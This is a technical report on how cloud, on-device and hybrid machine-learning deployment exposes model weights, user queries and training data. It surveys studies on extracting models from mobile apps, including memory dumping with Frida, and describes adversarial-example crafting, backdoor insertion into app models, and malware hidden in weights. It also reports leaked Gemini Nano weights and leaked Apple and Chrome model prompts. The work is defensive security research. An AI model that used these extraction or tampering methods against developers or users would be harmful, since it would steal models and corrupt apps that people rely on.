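# Who can see the model, the queries and the training data: cloud, on-device and hybrid machine learning compared

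## What can leak from a deployed model, and who is in a position to see it

Companies deploy machine learning models in three main ways. In cloud inference, the model runs on a provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. In on-device inference (or edge inference), it runs on the user's phone or other nearby hardware. Hybrid inference divides the work between the device and a server. Engineers usually choose among these based on speed, cost and model size, but the choice also determines who can copy the model, who can read what people ask it, and how easily an outsider can learn about its training data.

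### Weights, queries and training data

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a structure that specifies how to combine them. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The model then runs without those examples, so anyone who has the weights and the structure has a working copy. On a phone, both are usually in one file. *SoK*, a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) of attacks and defences for AI on phones, lists what such a file contains: the structure, the weights, the format of inputs and outputs, and extras such as category labels or a vocabulary. The common formats have recognisable file extensions, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT and .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML.

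To answer a query, software turns the photo or text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, each of which multiplies and adds its inputs using its own weights. The values between input and output are called activations. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, explains that this arithmetic needs direct access to the inputs and weights and gives direct access to the outputs. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but the processor has to work on the unencrypted values. According to the paper, homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The query and the weights are therefore both unencrypted on whichever machine does the computing, so it matters a great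 deal who controls that machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties with different interests. The model owner wants to keep the weights from the user and from the company that runs the hardware. The user wants to keep inputs and outputs from the model owner and the hardware company. The hardware company wants to assure everyone that it cannot see the weights, inputs or outputs. Training data brings in other interests, often those of people who take no part in the transaction.

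Consider a hypothetical app that classifies photos of skin marks. A company starts from a public image model and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of examples, in this case private images from a hospital. The resulting weights are the company's product. A user's photo belongs to the user and may reveal a diagnosis. The training images are of patients who may never have heard of the app. The weights and the users' photos can leak separately, because a stolen copy of the weights contains nothing about those photos and a server log of photos doesn't contain the weights. The weights are more closely linked to the training images, because training fits the weights to those images and can leave traces of them.

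### The route of a query

Suppose first that the skin app uses the cloud. The app shrinks the user's photo and sends it over an encrypted connection, and the server decrypts it, runs the model and returns a result. Huang and colleagues describe the phone as only an entry point that gathers the data, builds the request and displays the answer, while the model and all its activations stay on the server. Chat models follow the same route with one more stage. *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge* (Wu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that first reads the whole prompt, storing intermediate values for reuse, and then produces the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

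In the on-device version, the company ships the model file with the app. In Huang and colleagues' example of skin cancer recognition, the app converts the photo into an array of numbers, a local model processes it, and the screen shows a melanoma prediction with a referral to a dermatologist, all without a network connection.

Hybrid designs differ a good deal in what they send. In one form, the phone runs the first layers of a model and uploads the activations, and the server runs the rest. Wu and colleagues split Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with published weights, this way, putting one of its 32 layers on a small computer that stood in for the phone. A 200-token prompt required an upload of 2.3 megabytes, and the first token of the reply arrived after 367 milliseconds, compared with 73 when the device sent the prompt itself. The raw text stayed on the device, but Wu and colleagues warn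 that activations may still reveal the input or allow someone to reconstruct it. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a related design, in which the cloud receives arrays of features instead of text, and also treats leakage from these values as a risk that needs its own protection.

Another form, speculative decoding, pairs two models to generate text faster. A small model on the phone guesses the next few tokens, and a large one on the server checks the guesses in a single pass. In Wu and colleagues' version, the device first sends the entire prompt as token identifiers, which are positions in a vocabulary that the server also has, so the server can convert them back into text. *FlexSpec* (2026) also sends token identifiers, because activations take up far more bandwidth.

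A hybrid app can also send each query whole to either a local or a remote model. The skin app might handle clear cases on the phone and forward the doubtful ones. PrismML, a company that compresses models, recommends this arrangement for AI agents in *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, with routine and privacy-sensitive tasks going to the local model and the hardest steps to the cloud. A forwarded query is as exposed as any other cloud query.

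The word "edge" can be misleading. The edge server in Wu and colleagues' work is close to the user, but the user does not control it, so in terms of secrecy it is no different from any other server.

### The possible observers

The first possible observer is the device holder, who may be an ordinary user or an attacker who installed the app to take it apart. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on the stored model file more practical than attacks that need control over someone else's inputs, since the attacker can work on a private installation for as long as necessary. Spying on another person's phone while it runs a model is much harder. Other software on the device is also a possible observer. The operating system normally keeps apps apart, but if that separation fails, other programs can read the decrypted model and the values it is processing in memory.

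The app developer is also in a position to see the photo, because its code handles the photo before the model does. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for companies that install AI systems on their own premises, makes the application developer responsible for prompt handling, logging and retention. The developer has the same responsibilities on a phone. On-device inference removes the need to upload the photo, but an app with network access can still upload a copy. In the skin app, the developer and the model owner are the same company. Many other apps call someone else's model, so two companies may see the query.

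A network observer, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, sits between the phone and the server. Encryption hides the photo from this observer, but not everything about the exchange. *Security Model*, from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, lists timing, message sizes and the identity of the model as information that can remain observable when the contents are hidden.

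Cohere also describes who and what is involved in handling a typical hosted request after it arrives. The model provider supplies the weights, a software layer loads and runs them, and an operator combines the parts into a service. The cloud host rents out the machines and, without special hardware protection, can read anything in their memory. The skin company's host could therefore in principle take the weights as well as the photos. Other customers of the same host may share the hardware. Software barriers normally separate them, but *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists this sharing among the concerns about cloud machine learning services.

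Courts have no direct view of the data, but they can order a company to produce what it holds. A December 2025 essay, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, presents protection from subpoenas as a selling point of clouds whose data even the operator cannot read. An ordinary provider cannot claim that it is technically unable to read the queries it has kept. If a query never left the phone, a court has to seek it from the phone or its holder.

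### Exposure by default

With ordinary encryption on the connection and no further defence, the skin app's secrets are open to these parties:

| Architecture | Weights | Query | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Model provider and cloud host. The device holder gets only answers. | App developer, model provider and cloud host; courts, if anyone keeps a record. Network observers see timing and size. | No records reach the user. Anyone who can send queries can look for traces in the answers. |
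| On-device | Device holder; other software if the phone's isolation fails. | Device holder and the app; the developer if the app sends a copy. | No records in the model file. The device holder can search the weights themselves for traces. |
| Hybrid, one model split | First layers: device holder. The rest: model provider and cloud host. | Server side gets activations, which may allow reconstruction, and usually the result. | As in the cloud, with the first layers also open to inspection. |
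| Hybrid, two models paired | Small model: device holder. Large model: model provider and cloud host. | Server side gets the text as tokens. | Small model as on-device, large model as in the cloud. |
| Hybrid, queries routed | Local model: device holder. Remote model: model provider and cloud host. | Local queries as on-device, forwarded queries as in the cloud. | Local model as on-device, remote model as in the cloud. |

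Security researchers distinguish the first two rows by the type of access an observer has. White-box access lets an observer read the weights and activations, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. A customer of the cloud version has black-box access, while the holder of a phone with the model on it has white-box access unless something prevents it. White-box access includes everything that black-box access allows, since a person with the weights can run the model privately, as often as they like, without a provider counting their queries or cutting them off. Dang and colleagues list two ways an attacker can use black-box access: copying a model through its answers, and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

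Moving the model to the phone therefore shields the query from the provider and exposes the weights to the device holder. NVIDIA describes the same conflict for businesses, with AI laboratories serving their models from the cloud to protect them, while corporate customers would prefer to process their data in places they control. A cloud provider that misbehaves can read every user's photos at once. A phone app gives every user a complete copy of the weights, and if even one user publishes that copy, the company cannot take it back.

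On-device inference protects the new photos that users take. If the model was trained on a hospital's patient photos, it also gives strangers a closer look at whatever the weights retain of those photos, even though the patients are not party to this tradeoff.

How much these leaks matter depends on the assumptions made about the parties. An honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. For example, a skin-app provider might return correct results while quietly studying the photos. A provider that swapped in a different model would not be honest-but-curious, because it would be breaking the procedure. Dang and colleagues note that a cloud provider may be trusted, honest-but-curious or partly compromised, depending on the deployment, and that a defence suited to one case may be wrong for another.

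Hardware can ease this trade-off. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose code and data are inaccessible to the operating system and, by design, to the machine's owner. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware also disables debugging tools inside the TEE and can issue an attestation, a signed report of which software is running there. In a data centre, a TEE can hide the query from the cloud host. On a phone, it is usually used to hide the model's weights from the person holding the device. Huang and colleagues describe designs that place either the whole model or only selected layers inside the TEE.

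### What phone models can do in late 2026

The weights on a phone are worth stealing only if the model is good, and phone models have become much better. In April 2026 the Android Developers Blog (2026) reported that more than 140 million devices had Gemini Nano, Google's built-in Android model. Google's Pixel 11 phones, introduced in August (Boone and Rathi, 2026), run the latest version. In June Apple announced two on-device models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. The larger model stays in the device's flash storage until particular parts are needed for a prompt, and between 1 and 4 billion of its weights are active at a time. It is due in fall 2026 on Macs and on the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Apple sends more demanding work to server models.

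Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) tested 41 compressed models that fit within 8 gigabytes of memory, and 33 of them ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 3-billion-weight model and one of two tied for first, solved 96% of the competition mathematics problems and 67% of the graduate-level science questions. But it was slow, and when the testers limited each answer to what the phone could generate in a minute, its average score fell from 63 to 18. All the models were poor at recalling facts, and the best answered 15% of the knowledge questions correctly. The models scored near zero on long tasks that separate the leading cloud models.

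Compression is allowing larger models to run on phones. PrismML shrank Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B model from about 54 gigabytes to 3.9 by storing little more than one bit per weight. The compressed model fits on an iPhone 17 Pro and keeps 90% of the original's average score on 15 benchmarks, with larger losses in tool use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone* that Apple was in early talks with the company.

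Much of this capability is already public, though. PrismML gives away its compressed model under an open licence, so nobody gains by extracting it from a phone. The weights that need protecting are those that contain something private, such as Apple's own or the skin company's fine-tuned version of a public model. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, studied the larger model on a Mac only from the outside. Ordinary system tools were still enough to locate the 4.95-gigabyte file that holds the weights and to trace which parts of it the computer read. The skin company would be putting its own file on every customer's phone, including those of customers who ignore licences.

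## How models are taken out of mobile apps

A competitor who wants the skin company's weights can install the app from the store like any other customer and take it apart on their own phone. Since 2019, researchers have examined hundreds of thousands of apps this way, mostly on Android, whose app packages are easier to obtain and open than Apple's.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed account in *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They wrote two tools and kept them simple to see what a competent but unexceptional attacker could achieve. ModelXRay searches an app's files without running the app, and ModelXtractor copies models out of memory while the app runs.

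### Finding the model file

An Android app is a single package that free tools can unpack into program code, images and other files. If the app includes a model, it is usually among these files. The simplest way to find it is to look for the file extensions used by common machine learning frameworks, the software libraries that load and run models. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues, which extracted 211 models from 16,500 apps on Google Play.

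File names don't reliably identify models, though. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 machine learning apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention. The most common extension for models was .bin, which programmers use for many kinds of files. ModelXRay therefore first searches the app's compiled libraries for words such as "tensorflow" or "caffe" that identify a framework. It then looks for files whose name or folder suggests a model, and discards any smaller than 8 kilobytes or with an unlikely extension such as .jpg. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 apps that the tool had flagged, and 97 did use machine learning.

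Keyword searches can produce false matches. Ren, Zuo and colleagues found in *DeMistify* (2024) that ModelXRay's search for "rnn", short for recurrent neural network, also matched the unrelated name "PatternNode". They instead trained a classifier on the text inside the apps' libraries. It identified machine learning apps with 98.4% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for ModelXRay on the same 304 apps.

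Another way to find models is to search the contents of each file. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for the markers that frameworks write into their files, such as "TFL3" in Google's format. They then tried to load each candidate with the framework's own software. Any file that loaded was an unprotected, working model.

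Some developers compile the model into program code instead of shipping a separate model file. This makes extraction harder, but Huang and colleagues describe a tool called REDLC that analyses such programs and rebuilds a model that an attacker can retrain. Other apps download their models after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine learning libraries but no model, so unpacking these apps gives an attacker no model to copy.

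### Testing for encryption

Some of the model files are encrypted. Well-encrypted data looks like random noise, and ModelXRay tests for this by measuring a file's entropy, which describes how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If p(i) is the fraction of bytes in the file that have the value i, the entropy in bits per byte is:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, 255

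Values that never occur contribute nothing to the sum. A file that repeats a single value has an entropy of 0. If all 256 values are equally common, each p(i) is 1/256, its logarithm is −8, and the entropy reaches its maximum of 8.

Unencrypted model files score lower than encrypted ones because their contents are more regular. They include layer names and other text, and most weights are small numbers whose binary forms begin similarly. Sun and colleagues found that unencrypted models from the Chinese app store 360 Mobile Assistant typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. They set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, the average score of the encrypted files they had sampled.

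The test produces both false negatives and false positives. Since the threshold is an average, some encrypted files probably fall just below it, especially small ones, which have too few bytes to use every value evenly. Compressed files also score close to 8, so ModelXRay has to exclude them by their format. The researchers later examined 23 Google Play apps that the tool had marked as having encrypted models, and found that two had no encryption and one had no machine learning.

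Entropy also doesn't detect weaker protection, such as scrambled layer names or a file format that only one company's software can read. Sun and colleagues count obfuscated models as unprotected, because an attacker can often reuse a model without understanding its insides. Xu and colleagues had counted every file that the standard software could not open as encrypted. The published percentages depend heavily on which definition is used.

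### Capturing the decrypted copy

Encrypting the stored model file, known as encryption at rest, stops an attacker who only unpacks the app, but not one who runs it. The processor needs the unencrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them on hardware that the attacker controls.

Hiding the key better doesn't fully protect a model, because the phone must still decrypt the model before using it. Nayan and colleagues note that some apps ship the key or licence needed for decryption in the same package as the model. Apple delivers the key separately. According to SecuRing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Apple's developer software encrypts the model with AES-128, a standard cipher, and uploads the key to Apple's server. The phone downloads the key when the user first opens the app, and a heavily obfuscated Apple system called FairPlay handles the decryption. An attacker who unpacks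 the app therefore finds no key, but a phone with a legitimate copy of the app still receives the key and decrypts the model.

ModelXtractor copies decrypted models from the memory of Android apps. It relies on Frida, a widely used tool that inserts extra code into a running app. By default, when the app is about to release a block of memory large enough to hold a model, ModelXtractor copies the block first. By then the app has finished decrypting the model. Only a few functions release memory, so the tool has few to monitor. If this fails, the attacker can copy all of the app's working memory or monitor the functions that load and decrypt models.

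The attacker then has to recognise the model among the copied blocks. Many models contain layer names such as "conv1" or "relu", or a marker for their format. When the format is unknown, Sun and colleagues look for a block the same size as the encrypted file, since programmers usually reserve that much space for the decrypted version. For known formats, they check the result by opening it with public model-reading software.

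Extra layers of encryption did little to protect the models in the cases that Sun and colleagues examined. A loan app encrypted each of its models, bundled them into one file and encrypted that file, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. The default extraction method failed on this app, but a copy of its whole working memory contained the weights.

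Getting the app to load its model is often the hardest part. With the skin app, taking a photo would be enough. Some loan and banking apps in the study required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. Sun and colleagues needed less than an hour for some camera apps, but estimated that the worst cases could take several hours.

Nayan and colleagues had less success with ModelXtractor on newer apps. They tried it on 10 randomly chosen encrypted models in formats the tool supports, and extracted no complete, usable model. Inexperience with the tool is an unlikely explanation, because the team included Ruimin Sun, a co-author of the original study. Some apps resisted Frida, others never ran their models, and the researchers had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. Several of these obstacles are unrelated to the strength of the encryption, and a more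 patient attacker might overcome them.

Encryption is still worthwhile for the skin company. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in about 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6, so the user would hardly notice the delay. Attackers can collect unprotected models automatically from thousands of apps, but to get an encrypted one they have to spend time on that specific app. A competitor who wants this company's model may well do that.

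### How many apps protect their models

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. They found 1,468 apps with on-device models, 1,341 that used remote models and 182 that used both. The remote figure is probably too low, because the researchers looked only for services from Google, Amazon and Baidu.

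Most of the remote models handled speech and language, and the researchers found none in a security-critical role. On-device models often checked people's identities, for example through liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. An attacker who obtains such a model can study how to fool it.

Of the 1,468 apps with on-device models, 602 (41%) did not encrypt them. The share of these apps with protected models was 26% on Google Play, 59% on Tencent My App and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. The overall result depends heavily on 360 Mobile Assistant, because 1,131 of the apps came from there. Framework suppliers may explain part of the difference between stores. More than 79% of apps that used the framework of SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, had protected models, compared with around 20% of those that used TensorFlow, Google's framework.

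Many apps contain several models, and 4,254 of the 6,522 models (65%) were unprotected. The paper incorrectly gives this share as 77%.

In the abstract published in August 2021, Sun and colleagues report the study's best-known result, that they extracted models from 66% of the apps that used protection. There were 866 such apps, but the researchers tried only 82. They got the model to run in 29 and captured models from 18 of those. The 18 apps are 62% of the 29, slightly less than the printed figure, and 22% of the 82. The researchers also gave priority to popular models and to apps that looked easy, so neither 62% nor 22% is a good estimate for protected apps as a whole.

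Sun and colleagues found the models from these 18 apps in 347 apps altogether, because developers often buy the same model from the same supplier. They report this as 43% of all apps with protected models, though 347 of 866 is 40%. They identified shared models by comparing digital fingerprints of the encrypted files, without attacking all 347 apps. An attacker who captures a shared model from one app does not need to attack the others. The most widely shared model, a SenseTime liveness model, was in 81 apps.

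The researchers contacted 12 major vendors and received five replies. One vendor had not known that its models could leak. Another was waiting for hardware that could protect its models.

### Using a model without copying its weights

An attacker can also use the app's own code to run the model without extracting it. Ren and colleagues' tool, DeMistify, traces which functions in the app lead to the model, works out their order and the values they need, and writes a script that calls them with the attacker's own photos or recordings. The app itself then checks the licence, decrypts the model and returns the answers. Generating a script took about a minute on average.

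Ren and colleagues started with 427,471 popular free apps from Google Play, as of September 2021. They identified 2,207 with on-device machine learning and kept 1,511 after removing those that crashed or had no relevant function. DeMistify obtained correct results from 1,250 of them, or 83%.

The researchers gained unlimited black-box access to the models in these 1,250 apps, but not necessarily to their weights. That access is enough to use a model for free or to train an imitation of it.

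DeMistify worked on 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models (45%), but on 940 of the 1,025 with models in custom formats (92%). Custom formats can make the weights hard to read, but they are no obstacle to this attack because the app already contains the code to read its own file. The lower rate for encrypted models is harder to interpret, because many of the 50 failures the researchers examined were due to limitations of the analysis software.

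### Other counts on Android and iPhones

Deng and colleagues examined 62,583 Android apps and found 960 models in 568 of them, or 245 models after removing duplicates. Of these, 177 were unprotected. Another 60 were protected, but the researchers captured them from memory by intercepting the code that loaded them. The remaining 8 used closed frameworks, so the team could only send them inputs through the app. The 60 captures confirm that the method works beyond Sun and colleagues' small sample, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

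iPhone apps are harder to collect. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, wrote scripts that logged in with an Apple account and downloaded free apps as a customer would. By the end of September 2022 they had 2,907 apps, and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. The sample favours apps with models, because the researchers searched for typical machine learning features and for iPhone versions of Android apps that were already known to contain models. Among the 2,312 top-rated free apps alone, 190 (8%) had on-device models.

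A model file found on an iPhone is also less useful than one found on Android. Hu and colleagues call models in Core ML, Apple's framework, "gray-box" because outsiders can learn about their structure but cannot readily read their weights. The researchers ran each file on random data to confirm that it was a real model. A model with Apple's encryption would presumably fail this test and be left out of the count, so the study cannot show how many developers use that encryption.

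Nayan and colleagues made the most recent of these counts, using about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 to 2023. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. With ModelXRay, they could extract 49% of all the models, and 34% of the distinct ones, without any decryption. Both shares rose over the four years, even though more protection tools had become available.

| Study | Apps examined | Apps with on-device models | Unprotected models |
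|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 Android apps | 1,468 | 65% of 6,522 |
| Deng and colleagues | 62,583 Android apps | 568 | 72% of 245 distinct models |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471 Android apps | 1,511 after manual checks | 61% of 15,435, plus 37% in custom formats |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,907 iPhone apps | 334 | Not measured |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 Android apps | Not stated | 49% of 16,500; 34% of about 3,000 distinct models |

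The percentages don't form a trend. Ren and colleagues used the same entropy threshold as Sun and colleagues, but found that only 2% of models were encrypted. If custom formats counted as unprotected, as they do in a test based on entropy alone, their share of unprotected models would be 98% instead of 61%. Duplicates also affect the percentages, since one popular unprotected model can appear in hundreds of apps. Across the Android studies, between a third and three quarters of models had no protection that would delay an attacker who can unpack an app.

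### Apps with language models

All of these measurements date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest apps in them are from 2023. Most of the models were small and specialised. The ones Sun and colleagues captured ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes, and the average model in the iPhone study was 0.45 megabytes.

More recent reviews have not replaced these figures. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and takes its app counts from Nayan and colleagues and from Ren and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' survey of July 2026 relies largely on the same studies for extraction from apps.

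No comparable count seems to exist yet for apps with language models. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) collected 149 Android apps that use them, but all were open-source projects on GitHub, and the study examined how developers build and maintain such apps, not how many models an attacker could extract. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a hardware defence for language models on phones, supports its case with an earlier study of app protection instead of a new survey.

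The old percentages may not apply to apps that use language models. A language model often takes up gigabytes, so a developer has good reason to have the app download it after installation, and the usual method of unpacking the app would then miss it. Many developers also use public models such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, which are not worth extracting unless the developer has fine-tuned them.

Encryption at rest has the same weakness, however. *TZ-LLM* notes that phone owners can jailbreak their devices (remove the manufacturer's restrictions), and that attackers can read the weights from memory even if the developer encrypted the file. *FlexServe* (2026) considers an attacker who uses a software flaw to take control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. This attacker could steal both the weights and the user's prompts, even from someone else's phone. Android's kernel is based on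 Linux, which has about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities.

### Models supplied by the operating system

Many apps with language features now contain no language model of their own. On Android, app developers don't have to distribute Gemini Nano because a system service called AICore downloads and updates it, according to Google's developer documentation. Apps can call Gemini Nano to summarise or proofread text and to describe images (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025, *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*). Apple (2025) similarly opened its own on-device model to app developers.

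Unpacking one of these apps yields only the code that calls the model. The weights belong to Google or Apple and are stored elsewhere on the device, under the operating system's control, so a leak from the app cannot expose them. But a single successful extraction from the operating system would reveal a model that many apps depend on. This arrangement would be of limited use to the skin company, because its product is its own fine-tuned model.

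People have found the files of such models, but the clearest documented cases come from desktop computers. In 2024 someone took Gemini Nano's weights from a test version of Google's Chrome browser and posted them publicly on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The page, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, includes instructions for running the model outside the browser. The weights were in a file called weights.bin in the user's own application data, so no encryption had to be broken.

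Chrome has since spread this file much more widely. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (May 2026) reported that the desktop browser downloads the multi-gigabyte file by default, and that Google was introducing a setting that lets users delete it. The Chrome and Android versions of Gemini Nano may differ, so the public copy does not prove that the weights on Pixel phones have leaked.

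The instructions given to a model can also leak. The marketing agency DEJAN opened one of Chrome's configuration files and recovered an approximate version of the prompt that Gemini Nano uses to detect scams. It contains instructions to identify the brand a web page represents and the page's purpose. A scammer could use the prompt to test pages before publishing them.

In August 2024, a Reddit user found what appeared to be prompts for Apple's AI features, in readable text, in the system files of a macOS test release, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions*. It was unclear whether these were the exact instructions behind the results that users see. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that they included a safety filter for images, and expected that people would easily trick it into producing offensive content.

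A desktop user can usually open the model's folder with ordinary software, whereas Android and iOS keep system files out of reach unless the owner bypasses the phone's restrictions. No equally well-documented extraction of Gemini Nano from an Android phone, or of Apple's model from an iPhone, appears to be public. This is weaker evidence that phones protect these models than known failed attempts would be, particularly because a version of Gemini Nano is easier to get from a laptop.

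## What extracted models are used for, and what software protection changes

The simplest use of an extracted model is to run it. A competitor who copies the skin company's file gets a working classifier without paying for the hospital's images or the training, and can sell it inside a rival app. Ren and colleagues showed with DeMistify that reusing a model doesn't always require copying it. Either way, the model owner loses money. Other attacks harm the people who rely on the model, either by feeding it inputs that produce wrong answers or by altering the model itself.

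### Misleading inputs

An adversarial example is an input with changes so small that a person would hardly notice them, but which make a model give the wrong answer. Attackers find these changes with gradients. For each pixel of a photo, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as that pixel gets brighter. Training software uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels so that the error grows. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

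x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original photo, y is its correct label, L is the model's error and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases L. Someone with only black-box access cannot compute ∇ₓL directly, so they have to estimate it from many queries or compute it on an imitation of the model.

A model file from an Android app doesn't provide gradients directly. Most of these studies examine Google's mobile format, whose software runs a model but doesn't calculate gradients, and Google no longer offers a tool for converting the file back into a trainable model. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) got around this by building a model closely related to the app's.

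Huang and Chen's method works because many developers start from a public model and fine-tune it. They first compared the layers of the extracted model with those of public models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model library. If the structures were at least 80% similar, they treated the public model as the ancestor. They then looked for the longest run of layers with identical weights to see how much of the ancestor the developer had left unchanged. Next, they trained a new model from the same ancestor with just two classes, the one they wanted the app to get wrong and the one the app most often confused with it. This model was trainable, so they could use its gradients to craft images, and many of those images also fooled the app's model.

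In laboratory tests, the full method fooled the target model with 20% to 78% of the images, depending on the model, the task and how the images were crafted. Images crafted using only the public ancestor fooled it 4% to 34% of the time.

Huang and Chen then tested the attack on real apps. Among 63,112 apps from Google Play, they found 394 with models in Google's format. They excluded 280 that used only Google's stock models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. Of the remaining 114, 53 contained a fine-tuned public model, and the attack worked on 38 of these (72%). That rate applies only to apps whose model is recognisably derived from a public one, and the 38 apps are about a tenth of the 394. In most of the failures, either the app had no readable list of labels or the task was so rare, such as recognising prostate cancer, that they could not find enough images to train on.

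One of the 38, a skin cancer app, misclassified 47 of 50 altered melanoma images and in one example told the user that their skin was healthy. A traffic sign app misread 38 of 50 stop signs. An app that reads out banknotes for people with impaired vision failed on 28 of 50 images, and identified a 500-rupee note as a 2,000-rupee one.

Deng and colleagues had less success with standard methods, which worked directly on only 16 (6.5%) of the 245 distinct models they found. A model file often doesn't specify how the app scales and crops a photo before the model receives it, or what the outputs mean. An attacker needs this information to craft a useful image. The researchers wrote software that recovers it from the app's code, which raised the number of models they attacked successfully to 116 (47%).

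*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presents a tool, REOM, that removes the need for a look-alike. REOM converts a model from Google's mobile format to ONNX, a common exchange format. It then removes or translates the parts that would block further conversion and produces a model for PyTorch, a research framework that can compute gradients. REOM converted most of the models tested, and the converted models differed little from the originals. The inference-only format therefore delays gradient-based attacks but does not prevent them.

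A phone model can also help attackers fool a related model that never leaves the provider's servers. Companies often make the phone version by compressing the server version, so the two tend to make similar mistakes. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) examines 19 such pairs of image classifiers. In the best case for the attacker, every image crafted on the phone version also fooled the server version. If the skin company keeps a larger model in the cloud for doubtful cases, attackers can use the small model in its app to craft images that may fool the larger one, without sending any queries for the company to notice.

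### Altered models and the limits of these attacks

An attacker can also change a model and distribute it in a repackaged copy of the app. A common aim is to add a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern on a traffic sign. Huang and colleagues describe DeepPayload, a tool that adds a branch to the model's structure to detect the trigger and change the model's output.

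TYPHON, a 2026 tool, changes only a model's weights and leaves its structure alone. It rebuilds the read-only model file as a writable one, calculates new values for selected weights without any training, and writes them back. The altered model can perform badly on chosen inputs or contain a backdoor while still working well on ordinary inputs. The hard part is finding the few weights that control the targeted behaviour without using gradients.

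An attacker can sabotage an app's machine learning without changing the model. *Beyond the Model* (2023) reports an attack on the code that resizes, rotates or recolours a photo before inference. The researchers inserted malicious code into 261 of 320 apps (82%) that used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for mobile machine learning, and most of the modified apps they tested no longer worked properly on any input. *MalModel* describes a way to hide ordinary malware among a model's weights. In one real app, the hidden code read text messages and took screenshots. The attack was feasible in 41% of apps with on-device models, and none of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, detected it.

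However, holding a model doesn't give an attacker control of anyone else's phone or camera, and Huang and colleagues consider this a major gap between published attacks and practical ones. A patient normally takes their own photo with the skin app. A stranger could change the photo's pixels only by breaking into the phone or persuading the patient to install a repackaged app, and an attacker who could do that would have easier ways to cause harm. Huang and Chen also altered image files, not real signs or banknotes, so their results do not show that the same changes would still work if made to a real object and photographed.

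The risk is greater when the attacker supplies the input. For example, a fraudster trying to pass a bank's liveness check uses their own phone and can choose what the camera sees.

Research on defences has concentrated on model theft, the subject of half the defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial examples, but the review found no defence papers devoted to them. Huang and Chen suggest partial remedies, such as encrypting the list of labels or having several models, built from different public models, vote on each answer. Voting would multiply the computation on the phone.

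### Obfuscation

Obfuscation makes a model harder to read without changing its answers. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) presents a tool that does this for Google's format. The tool replaces layer names such as "conv2d" with random strings such as "wripyx", removes the weights from the model file, and adds false connections and extra layers. The developer ships the obfuscated file with a customised version of the software library that runs it.

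In a later test, standard tools for reading and converting model files failed on all ten obfuscated models. According to Huang and colleagues, the obfuscation tool slows inference by about 1% but adds 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app.

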